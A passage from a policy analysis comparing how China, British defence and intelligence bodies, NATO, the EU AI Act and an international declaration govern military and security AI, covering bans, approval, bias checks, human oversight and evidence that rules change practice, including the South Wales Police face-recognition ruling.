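If a weapon must have all five characteristics to fall under China's proposed ban, as the wording suggests, the ban would cover almost no weapons that a sensible commander would want. It would not cover a drone that hunted people across a city but could be recalled. China proposed regulating other autonomous weapons without banning them.

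China endorsed the 2023 summit text but rejected the 2024 one, mainly because of its language on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security. Yet two months later, Xi and Biden issued their joint statement on human control. China may have accepted that statement because it covered only the nuclear decision itself, while the summit text also covered actions that inform the decision.

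China has not published a document like JSP 936 that shows who in its armed forces approves risky systems or checks them for bias. Its diplomatic papers are therefore much better evidence of what it wants other countries to accept than of how its own forces behave.

### Evidence that rules change practice

The clearest British example comes from policing, where a binding duty, a person able to sue and a court willing to examine the evidence together led to a test for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken its legal duty to consider equality, because it had never properly checked whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The National Physical Laboratory later tested the software for South Wales Police and London's police, and published the results in 2023. It found that the differences in false matches between groups depended on the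 match threshold, and were not statistically significant at the stricter settings.

The same equality duty applies to the Ministry of Defence, but Parliament exempted MI5, MI6 and GCHQ.

| | JSP 936 | British intelligence oversight | NATO principles | EU AI Act | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bans** | None by name | None specific to AI | None by name | Several, but not for military or national security uses | None |
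| **Approval of risky uses** | Rises with the risk rating | Minister and judge, for bulk data | Left to members | Mostly the supplier's own checks, with some outside ones | Senior officials in each country |
| **Bias** | Teams must analyse and reduce it | No equality duty | Members should minimise it | Data checks for high-risk systems | Governments should minimise it |
| **Human oversight** | "Context-appropriate" involvement | Inspectors check how staff use data | Clear human responsibility | Required for high-risk systems | Training and an off switch |
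| **Published** | The directive and a yearly summary | Commissioner's reports and some tribunal rulings | The principles | The law and a partly public register | The text and its endorsers |
| **After a breach** | Halt the system if the harm is severe | Compensation or deletion | No penalty | Fines, outside the excluded field | No penalty |
| **Evidence of changed practice** | New posts and training, by the ministry's own account | The tribunal's ruling against MI5, on data rather than AI | No public measure | None for the excluded uses | No public measure |
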